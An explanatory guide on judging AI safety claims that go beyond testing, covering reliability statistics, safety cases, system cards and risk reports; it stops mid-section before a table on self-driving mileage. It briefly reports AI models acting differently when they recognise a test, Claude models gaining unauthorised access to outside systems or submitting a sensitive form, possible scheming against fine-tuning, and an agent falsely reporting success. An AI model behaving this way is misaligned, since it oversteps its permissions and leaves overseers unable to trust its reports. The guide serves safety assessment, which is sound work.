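# How to Judge AI Safety Claims That Go Beyond What Was Tested

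## Demonstrated and extrapolated claims about reliability

An AI safety claim is a statement, usually by the company that developed an AI system, that the system will not cause some kind of harm. Most such claims rest on tests done before the system's release, and most extend beyond those tests to more users, later months and settings the testers did not reproduce. To judge a claim, a reader must work out how much of it the tests support and how much trust the rest deserves. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and the car industry have dealt with the same problem for decades, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. PTC, an engineering software company, defines reliability as these engineers use the term in a product manual: the probability that an item does its job under given conditions for a given length of time. A reliability figure is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions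 and the length of time.

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Over two weeks, the agent completes 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, and the developer announces that it is safe for a year of use by millions of people. The tests showed only that this version of the agent completed these 3,000 tasks, in this test environment, without a serious failure. A demonstrated claim about reliability covers only the system, conditions and amount of use that somebody tested or observed. An extrapolated claim goes beyond at least one of these. The developer's announcement is an extrapolated claim, and it contains five separate projections.

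### Five projections in one announcement

The simplest extrapolation is from a limited test to much heavier use. Suppose two million people each give the agent ten tasks a week. That makes a little over a billion tasks in a year, or about 350,000 for every task in the test set. If the agent fails seriously on 1 task in 100,000, a run of 3,000 tests will most likely find no serious failures, but the year will still bring about 10,000. This happens even when real tasks look exactly like test tasks. For this reason, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish failures a test misses because real queries differ from test queries from those it misses merely because there are so many more real queries.

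A two-week test can also miss changes that occur over a year of use, however many tasks it includes. Websites change, users find new things to ask for, and people who want to misuse the agent learn what works. An agent that runs for days on one job may behave differently from one that starts afresh every ten minutes. A developer can make its test queries more like real ones by using data from a beta test (a trial release to a limited group), but, as Jones and colleagues note, this does not account for shifts over time.

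Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. One of these is the operational profile, the engineering term for how often each kind of task occurs in real use. If one test task in fifty involves a payment and one real task in five does, the test result gives payments far too little weight. The agent may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. The August *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists among the limitations of its argument that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. For electric components, the BSI standard *Electric components reliability reference conditions for failure rates and stress models* offers models for converting a failure rate at reference conditions into one for actual operating conditions, but AI developers have no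 such standard.

The agent will also change within a year. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and it dated one September 1, 2026, and another September 22. It ran new tests on the later model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 keeps the overall rating of low for the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, and refers readers to the August risk report. Anthropic had made this kind of projection more openly the year before. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes it in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). According to the review, Anthropic argued that its assessment of two Claude models also held for future models within a specified scope of applicability, which is the set of models and conditions an argument covers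 and the changes that would make it invalid.

Calling an agent "safe" covers everything it can do, but 3,000 tasks exercise only some of its abilities. If all the tasks were office work, they don't show whether the agent can break into a computer network. Developers often rely here on an inability claim, the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. How reliable that claim is depends on how thoroughly they looked for the ability. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

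A reviewer has to assess these projections separately because evidence for one may be useless for another. Testing the model on another million tasks would help a good deal in projecting its reliability over a larger volume of use, but would hardly help in projecting the reliability of next spring's version.

### Failure rate, confidence and doubt

Suppose the developer says it is 99% sure that the agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This claim involves two probabilities. The failure rate is the probability that the agent fails on one task, or per hour of use, and it is a fact about the agent and how people use it. The 99% is the developer's confidence, the probability that the claim about the rate is true, and the remaining 1% is its doubt.

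Confidence depends on what the developer knows. More testing can raise it without changing the agent, and a repair can lower the agent's failure rate before anyone has evidence that it did. On the usual statistical assumptions, 3,000 tasks without a failure support the developer's claim of a failure rate below one in 1,000 with about 95% confidence, not 99%. Someone who mistakes "99%" for the share of tasks that go well will expect around ten million failures in the agent's billion tasks. The developer has claimed that there will be fewer than about one million, with one chance in a hundred that this is wrong, and even one million is far more than most people would call safe.

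Reliability engineers have long made this distinction. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, describe a dependability case as reasoning that supports a claim "at a particular level of confidence". Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, write that engineers can rarely be certain of a safety claim. Much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance, so Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues expect expert judgment to keep a role.

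AI developers mostly use words where these engineers use numbers, which can make it unclear which probability has changed. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low. It cited "increased uncertainty" after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, so the change at least partly reflects lower confidence and does not necessarily mean that Anthropic measured more bad behaviour per task. In its August risk report, Anthropic uses words for both uncertainty and frequency. It calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to detect "very unlikely", which is a judgement about something unknown. It calls the expected harm from known misalignment "low", which combines how often the harm happens with how bad it is.

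If the claim falls within the 1% chance of being false, we also don't know how high the failure rate is. It might be 1 in 900, or 1 in 10. A careful developer therefore adds a back-up claim, a weaker bound on the failure rate that would still hold if the main claim were false. For the agent, the developer might be nearly certain that the rate is below 1 in 50. The reviewer can also apply a discount, the amount by which they weaken a claim to allow for the chance that its assumptions are false.

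### Safety cases, system cards and risk reports

Claims of this sort appear mainly in three kinds of document. One is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) borrows its wording from a UK defence standard, under which a system is safe only "for a given application in a given environment". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules towards setting goals, and left operators to show how they met them. Safety cases belong to the wider family of assurance cases, whose purpose, according to *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), is justifiable confidence that a claim is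 true.

The developer normally writes the safety case before a major decision, such as whether to release a system. An internal team or an outside body reviews it, and a board or a regulator then decides. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this process and assumes that the system is unsafe until the argument convincingly shows otherwise. It also sketches what a case for a current AI model might contain. In the sketch, risk is unacceptable if the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10 million per year or more. Nobody could demonstrate a bound like that by testing a model before release, so a developer who adopts it has to extrapolate. The sketch limits this extrapolation by having the developer allow a margin for the improvement it expects from further training and from a year of better prompting and supporting software. If the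 model's improvement exceeds that margin, the developer must prepare a new case.

Safety cases have long been in use, and most practitioners think they work, but Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence on whether they make systems safer. Habli and colleagues warn that a safety case can decline into paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft highlighted this danger.

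A system card is the document a developer writes and publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It sometimes includes results from outside testers, such as those METR supplied for Mythos 5.1. The card supports the decision to release that one model and the choice of safeguards for it. For example, the card for Opus 5.5 reports tests of its abilities in biology, AI research and hacking, and Anthropic's decision to give it the same expanded biological safeguards as two earlier models. The conditions of each test matter here too. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so in that respect customers use a better protected system than the testers did.

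A risk report is a developer's periodic argument about how much risk its models pose, including models used only inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February was the first under the current version of its policy. It covers all the company's activities, including security and monitoring, and addresses whether to continue developing and deploying AI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, calls for a report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some powers of oversight over the company, then receive the report and the internal criticism of it. Anthropic has also begun to publish individual reports in between. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations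 and internal use* (2026) includes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Such cases are worth reviewing because some come from ordinary work inside the company.

Outside review of risk reports is still experimental. Anthropic commits to it only when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for it. In practice, METR has reviewed parts of the August report under very different conditions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. The reviewers for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had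 extensive non-public data. They agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Reviewers who see only the argument can find faults in its reasoning, but they cannot check whether the developer describes the evidence accurately.

An outside body can also write the risk report itself, as METR did in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, judges in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the companies' own documents increase transparency but still depend largely on self-reporting, and this seems fair. This reliance affects whether a reader's trust is warranted, meaning based on evidence of trustworthiness.

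### Why extrapolation is unavoidable

If a developer reports only that the agent did not fail on 3,000 tasks, without projecting beyond them, the result is of little use to anyone deciding about a release. A larger test set would not remove the need to project. Jones and colleagues write that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. Even a thousand times more testing, or three million tasks, would amount to less than a third of one percent of the agent's year of use. The failures that matter most can be very rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, though the transcripts are too mixed to give a failure rate per task.

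Some extrapolated claims deserve far more belief than others. Jones and colleagues forecast rare behaviours for up to three orders of magnitude more queries than they had tested, assuming that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. The agent's developer has projected across more than five orders of magnitude and has given no reason to think that this assumption holds.

A reviewer can start by writing out the claim, including the system, conditions, amount of use and period it covers, and marking which parts were tested. The next step is to work out what failure rate the tests support and with what confidence. The reviewer can then look for evidence behind each remaining projection, whether to more or longer use, changed conditions, later versions or untested abilities. After that, the reviewer can lower their confidence in the claim to allow for assumptions that may be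 false, decide how much the developer's openness about gaps should count in its favour, and write a verdict that states when it expires.

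## How to separate what was tested from what is inferred

A reviewer can separate the tested parts of a safety claim from the inferred parts in six steps. The example is the agent from the previous section, which was tested on 3,000 tasks.

1. Write out the top claim with its system, conditions, amount of use and period. "The agent is safe" becomes "this version of the agent, in public use with its normal safeguards, will cause no serious failure in about a billion tasks during the year after release". If the developer left one of these out, write "not stated" and do not guess.
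2. Break the top claim into subclaims that would together make it true. The agent rarely fails on tasks like those in the test, the testers recognised failures when they saw them, the public's tasks resemble the test tasks, and neither the agent nor its uses will change much in a year.
3. Attach the evidence to each subclaim. The log of 3,000 tasks belongs to the subclaim about tasks like those in the test. The subclaims about the public's tasks and the coming year have no evidence at all.
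4. Mark every place where a claim is wider than its evidence. The usual places are the five projections from the previous section: volume, time, conditions, version and abilities.
5. Name the assumption that fills each gap, such as "the public's tasks in month ten will be like the test tasks". The evidence and the assumption together should make the subclaim follow. If they don't, an assumption is still missing.
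6. Ask what finding would defeat each assumption, and whether anyone has looked for it. A log from a beta test in which a fifth of the tasks involve payments would defeat the assumption about the public's tasks.

Naming the assumptions is the hardest step because people rarely write down what everyone on their team takes for granted. Safety engineers have a notation that helps.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

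In claims-arguments-evidence (CAE) notation, a claim is a statement that can be true or false, and evidence is an observation or a test result. An argument is the reason for thinking that the evidence establishes a claim, or that smaller claims together establish a larger one. The case forms a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the ends of the branches.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, add a strict rule that, wherever possible, the truth of the lower claims should guarantee the truth of the higher one. Few steps meet this standard as first written, so the writer of the argument adds a side claim, which closes the gap and needs its own evidence. If the writer cannot yet support a side claim, they can enter a placeholder that means "something missing here", which stays in the diagram as a reminder.

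*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example. A developer claims that it needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. This claim rests on three subclaims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five, and the company shuts the model down within one more. The total is seven days only if each stage begins as soon as the last one ends, so the developer has to add that as a side claim. The evidence for the one-day shutdown is a successful drill, but the claim is about a real emergency, in which a shutdown would cost the company money. The developer therefore needs another side claim, that the drill was representative of a real emergency.

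A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false. Here, Barrett and colleagues imagine evidence that managers under pressure to keep a system online do not follow the shutdown procedure. They distinguish three kinds of defeater:

- A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a real shutdown that took a week.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance if nobody timed the drill properly.
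- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. The drill may have gone exactly as recorded, but with managers who had agreed to it in advance.

Sound evidence can still be worthless for the claim at hand. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a team has thoroughly checked its method of judging test results, but against the previous version of the system. The requirements have since changed "a little". Without knowing what changed, they conclude that the check has no value as evidence about the new version. Their test is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of this is

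weight = [P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose a safe agent would pass a certain test 95% of the time and an unsafe one 90% of the time. A pass then has a weight of about 0.03, on a scale whose maximum is 1. If an unsafe agent would pass only 10% of the time, the weight is about 0.81. Bloomfield and Rushby do not recommend calculating the figure in most cases. They think reviewers gain a good deal just by asking the question and answering it in words.

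### A claim from a system card, marked up

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic says the model is at or slightly above Claude Mythos 5.1 in its ability to do AI research, but "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic adds that its internal measures show no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was consistent with this. The table separates the parts of this claim.

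| Part of the claim | Tested or observed | Inferred | Finding that would defeat the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research abilities at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1 | Results on Anthropic's evaluations | The evaluations exercise the abilities that matter in research | A kind of research work, missing from the evaluations, at which Opus 5.5 is far better |
| Far from substituting for research staff | No specific test named in the executive summary | Weaknesses seen in evaluations would also hold the model back in a researcher's whole job | A team that hands a researcher's job to the model for a month and loses nothing |
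| No sustained doubling of pace due to AI | Anthropic's internal measures up to the card's date | The measures would detect a doubling, and wider use of the model will not cause one | Project records that show a doubling the measures missed, or a jump in pace after release |
| External testing consistent with the above | METR's tests on five tasks | The results would have looked different if the claim were false | Similar results from a model that can replace researchers |

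The passage doesn't state how long the claim should hold, so the reviewer has to write "not stated" for the period. This omission matters most for the pace of development. METR (2026) distinguishes between two questions: whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research while the company was developing Opus 5.5, and whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate it now. Anthropic's internal measures cover past work, so they are better evidence about what AI had already done than about what this model will do.

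The external testing also supports less than it may first appear to. METR calls its evaluation preliminary. It had access to the model for ten business days and states that it did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policies or to assess the model's alignment. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the final text. None of this makes the findings wrong, but results can be "consistent" with a claim and equally consistent with its opposite. A reviewer should therefore ask what METR would have expected to see from a model that could replace researchers.

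The evidence supports a narrower claim. On Anthropic's evaluations, Opus 5.5 did about as well as Mythos 5.1 or slightly better, and up to September 2026 the company's own measures had not shown a sustained doubling of pace. These findings are still useful, and a reader can believe them without accepting any of the inferences in the table.

Claims about behaviour can also be divided into what was tested and what is inferred. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse. Its account of the model's safety relies largely on an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) puts the number at roughly 2,000. The audit can demonstrate a difference between models in simulation, but it is an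 inference that the difference carries over to customers' computers. Anthropic has made that inference somewhat better supported by adding scenarios modelled on real incidents, and it acknowledges that its alignment testing "still has limits".

### Assurance 2.0 and the attempt to put numbers on confidence

Somebody has to decide whether the gaps in a marked-up claim are small enough to accept. Assurance 2.0, the framework that Bloomfield and Rushby introduced in 2020, is a method for making that decision by examining a case from three views. In the positive view, the author builds the strongest argument available, with sound steps and weighty evidence. In the negative view, the author and outside critics search for defeaters and try to answer them. Until they resolve a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim above it count as unsupported. In the residual view, the author lists the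 doubts that remain, and whoever is responsible decides whether to accept the risk. The aim is a case with no credible doubts left that would change the decision.

A reviewer can read Anthropic's risk reports this way, although Anthropic does not present them in this form. In the August report, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims about misalignment. The claim that its threat modelling is sufficient is a side claim, because the other seven could all be true and the conclusion still false if the company had overlooked a route to catastrophe. The report's list of limitations, which includes the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, belongs to the residual view.

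Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to a published template for a safety case, in which a developer argues that its model cannot help with serious cyberattacks. They also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be. The framework offers two methods. The first multiplies the confidence in each element that a claim depends on, which assumes that the elements are independent. The second adds up the doubts about the elements and subtracts the total from 1, which gives a cautious lower limit on confidence.

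The seven-day shutdown argument has seven elements: three items of evidence, a side claim for each, and the side claim about delays. Multiplying invented confidence values of between 60% and 90% for these elements gives about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to 150%, so the lower limit on confidence is zero. To reach 95% confidence, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every element. This argument was only a fragment of a case. For an argument with 500 elements, each held with 99.3% confidence, the same multiplication would give about 3% confidence.

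These results partly reflect the method. Each added element brings some doubt, so a thorough case scores lower than a careless one that leaves out its assumptions. Multiplication also treats every element as necessary, although some arguments give several separate reasons for the same conclusion. Anthropic argues this way when it rates undetected severe misalignment "very unlikely". It gives four supporting claims, from experience with earlier models to its assessment of the current ones, and rates the possibility "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" in each. Four moderate reasons can strongly support a conclusion, but only if they would not all fail together. If Anthropic's tests had also missed misalignment in earlier models, its experience with those models and its assessment of the current ones would both be misleading in the same way.

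The numbers were more useful for comparison. Barrett and colleagues considered two defeaters, or reasons the shutdown argument might fail: new attacks sometimes go undetected for weeks, and managers might not follow the shutdown procedure. With their invented figures, resolving the doubt about detection would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving the one about managers would raise it only to 20%. A team with limited time should therefore start with detection. The paper also proposes a score that combines this gain with the probability that the defeater is real and the effort of investigating it. In its example, the probability counts for about ten times as much as the gain, so the ranking depends heavily on weights the team must choose.

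Finding credible numbers to start from was harder. Barrett and colleagues tried a panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, each with an expert role such as economist or policy analyst. The copies estimated probabilities, received a summary of the panel's answers and revised their own, for up to five rounds. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning that its probabilities more closely matched how often events happened. The panel also estimated probabilities for eight defeaters of the cyberattack template. Seven were between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%.

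Ten repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but its answers may still be wrong. Fifty copies of one model share its blind spots, and success with forecasting questions may not carry over to predicting how a company's managers would behave in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues expect human experts to remain involved for now. Like Bloomfield and Rushby before them, they conclude that the calculated confidence is useful for comparing arguments but should not be treated as the true probability that a system is safe. A reviewer who wants to lower a claim by a stated amount needs a different method, such as the numerical discounts described later.

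### What practitioners do

People who write safety cases professionally mostly don't use such numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 of them, who had an average of 16 years' experience in assurance and came from industries including cars, defence, rail and nuclear power. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, twelve used defeaters, and nine used checklists. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion, though only two had used such a method on a real system.

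Their objections match the difficulties Barrett and colleagues had. Some doubted that anyone could reliably turn a judgement about a piece of evidence into a number. Others thought a number with no basis was worse than none, because managers would trust it. There is also evidence against the methods themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples in 12 proposals for calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them.

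The strongest testimony in the interviews is for defeaters. One participant's company had already written several safety cases for its product before it first tried to doubt one systematically. It found about 25 new problems, and about a dozen had no easy fix. This is one person's recollection, and the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so the study cannot show how often the technique helps. But the example does show that a team can write several safety cases and still miss serious gaps.

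Participants also said that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, a problem that a reviewer of AI claims will face immediately. Engineers also disagree about how resolving a defeater should affect confidence in a claim. Some think it only restores the confidence a reader had before anyone raised the doubt, while others think a claim deserves more confidence after it has survived a challenge. The second view is reasonable if the challenge was a serious attempt to prove the claim false. Otherwise, a developer could gain credit by listing weak objections and answering them.

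So it matters who reviews the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of review, first by the case's authors, then by colleagues who did not work on it, and then by outsiders. They mention a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong inclination to confirm that the system was safe. A developer's list of limitations is a good place to start, but a reviewer should add to it before reading the developer's answers.

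### Whether AI safety cases have left safety engineering behind

The procedure so far is to take a developer's tests as given and work out how far their results apply. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) think this starting point is too narrow. AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, but Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if AI safety cases leave out the methods those industries use.

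Their main complaint is about timing. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one part of that argument. In most AI safety cases, the developer instead argues that a finished model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it before release. They also criticize how AI researchers use the notation. The cyberattack template that Barrett and colleagues studied includes evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting that evidence to the claim.

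Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram method similar to CAE and common in high-risk industries. The top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. They place two hazards beneath it: a model that only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model that helps someone build weapons of mass destruction. The developer has to show what it did about each hazard during development, at deployment and afterwards, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

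The complaint about timing matters for extrapolation. If an agent cannot make unauthorised payments because its designers gave it no access to payment details, a reviewer can extend that claim to tasks nobody tested, which a clean test record alone would not justify. But AI developers can explain much less of a model's behaviour from its design than engine makers can of an engine's, so they will have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues expect many of the quantitative methods of safety engineering to be difficult to apply to frontier AI.

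Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to the critique, but some of the work under criticism partly answers the objection. The critics acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the whole life of a system. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues had already redrawn the disputed claim about new cyberattacks, adding the missing arguments and side claims, though they do not consider the result a strong case. Their version lends the critique some support because it depends partly on a company's willingness to shut down its own product, which no test of the model could establish.

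## What a run of tests without failure can show

A test run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, it completes n independent tasks without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 in 100, the chance of completing 3,000 tasks without failure would be less than one in ten trillion. With a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would be about 74%. The developer's 3,000 tasks without failure therefore almost rule out a rate of 1 in 100 but provide little evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000.

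To find the limit, look for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in n tests can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, because ln 0.01 is about −4.6. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a safety system that responds correctly to 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act). They conclude with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000, which agrees with the rule, since 4.6 divided by 4,602 is about 0.001.

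In this derivation, 95% confidence means that if the failure rate were above the limit, a clean run this long would have had at most a 5% chance of happening. This differs from a 95% probability that the claim is true. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that the two meanings are radically different, although people use both to make decisions. To get the probability that the claim is true, a reviewer also needs a starting belief about the failure rate. A reviewer who starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely gets almost the same answer as the rule of three, but one who has reason to expect a bad agent should end up less than 95% sure.

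For the agent's 3,000 clean tasks, the limit is 1 serious failure in 1,000 tasks. At about a billion tasks a year, that would mean up to about 2,700 serious failures a day. The true number may be far lower, even zero, but these tests cannot establish that. The table gives the number of clean tasks needed to support stronger claims.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Clean tasks for 95% confidence | Clean tasks for 99% confidence | Failures the limit permits in a billion tasks |
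|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 |

The developer would need three billion clean tests, three times the agent's use in its first year, to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of serious failures in that year is no more than one.

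A single failure in 3,000 tasks raises the 95% limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630. The developer would then need roughly 4,700 tasks in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the developer excluded any failed tasks as glitches, and why.

### Four assumptions behind the limit

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and come from the real mix of uses, that the judge catches every failure, and that the system does not change.

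The mix of uses matters because even a large test set can include too few examples of an important use. If one test task in fifty involves a payment, the 3,000 tasks include only 60 payments. Sixty payments without a failure show that the agent fails on fewer than about 1 payment in 20. If a fifth of real tasks are payments, the agent could fail on 1 task in 100 overall, ten times the limit the developer claimed.

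The judge is whoever or whatever decides that a task went well, such as a person, a script or another model. A judge that catches only half of all failures doubles the limit, to 1 in 500. Worse, the failures it misses are often of one kind. A judge that reads only the agent's final message will miss every case in which the agent deletes the wrong file and reports success, so the clean run is no evidence about such cases. A developer can test the judge by planting known failures in the logs. By the rule of three, a judge that catches all of 60 planted failures probably misses fewer than 1 in 20, but this applies only to failures like the planted ones.

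Tests are independent if the result of one does not change the odds for the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons why failures cluster. One failure may corrupt a program's internal state and cause more, or a run of similar inputs may all be of a kind the program handles badly. Suppose the agent's developer wrote 100 tasks and made 30 variants of each by changing names and dates. If all variants of a task pass or fail together, the developer has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is 3 in 100.

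Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence between tests is sometimes harmless and sometimes makes a claim too optimistic. They also find cases in which a run without failures deserves less confidence than a run with some. This can happen because a run without failures may mean only that the tests covered easy cases, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that the tests also covered harder ones.

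If the system changes during testing, the earlier tests were of a different system. Suppose the agent fails on task 2,000, the developer repairs it, and it passes the next 1,000 tasks. A cautious reviewer counts only the last 1,000, which gives an upper limit of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. Counting all 3,000 assumes that the repair worked and broke nothing else. Zhao and colleagues describe the same difficulty with self-driving cars, whose makers update the software while they collect test miles. They suggest this is less of a problem if a simple, separate safety system prevents most accidents, because the car's overall reliability may then stay roughly constant while the rest of the software changes.

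### Why testing cannot establish very high reliability

Even if all four assumptions hold, some claims need more testing than anyone can do. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made this argument about aircraft, whose critical systems must each have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They do not think the requirement is unreasonable, because a system that just meets it still has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, demonstrating that a system meets the requirement would take three billion hours of operation without failure, or more than 300,000 years.

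Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should expect. After watching a program run for some time without failure, the observer should give even odds that it will run for that long again without failing. To give even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the observer must first watch a billion hours without failure. Someone who tests for 1,000 hours and then claims a million must have more or less believed the claim before testing.

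Finding and repairing faults doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini took failure data from tests of a command and control system and estimated, after about every tenth failure, how long the repaired program would run before failing again. Some of their results are below, with all times in the same unit.

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time divided by mean time |
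|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 288.8 | 22.1 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 437.5 | 37.0 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776.3 | 54.1 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054.1 | 70.1 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the program's expected time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers repair them early. The remaining faults take longer to find, and repairing each one helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. The table covers one program and one statistical model, but Littlewood and Strigini report seeing the same pattern consistently in their work. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that in some large systems repairs eventually became as likely to do harm as good.

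Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in the same year, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

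Butler and Finelli also tried reliability growth models, which estimate a repaired program's reliability from the failures found so far. In one experiment, repairs had cut a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. Even if the trend continued perfectly, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

The calculation allows an exception. If a system receives only one input a month and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would be enough. Whether testing is feasible depends on how many tests the tester can run compared with how many inputs the system will receive in use. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. But the agent will handle a billion tasks a year, and someone has to judge the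 result of every test.

Looking back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They think the main doubt is then about the simulation and the judge that decides whether each test passed. They also say the limit on what testing can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing somebody will pay for, correcting readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands. A reviewer of a claim about an AI agent should therefore ask how many tests it would take to support the claim and whether the developer ran them, rather than dismiss it merely because the claimed failure rate is small.

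### How many miles a self-driving car needs

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the formula behind the rule of three for driving without accidents, and related methods for fleets that have some. The table gives their results for three kinds of event, with the 2013 rate for human drivers in the United States.

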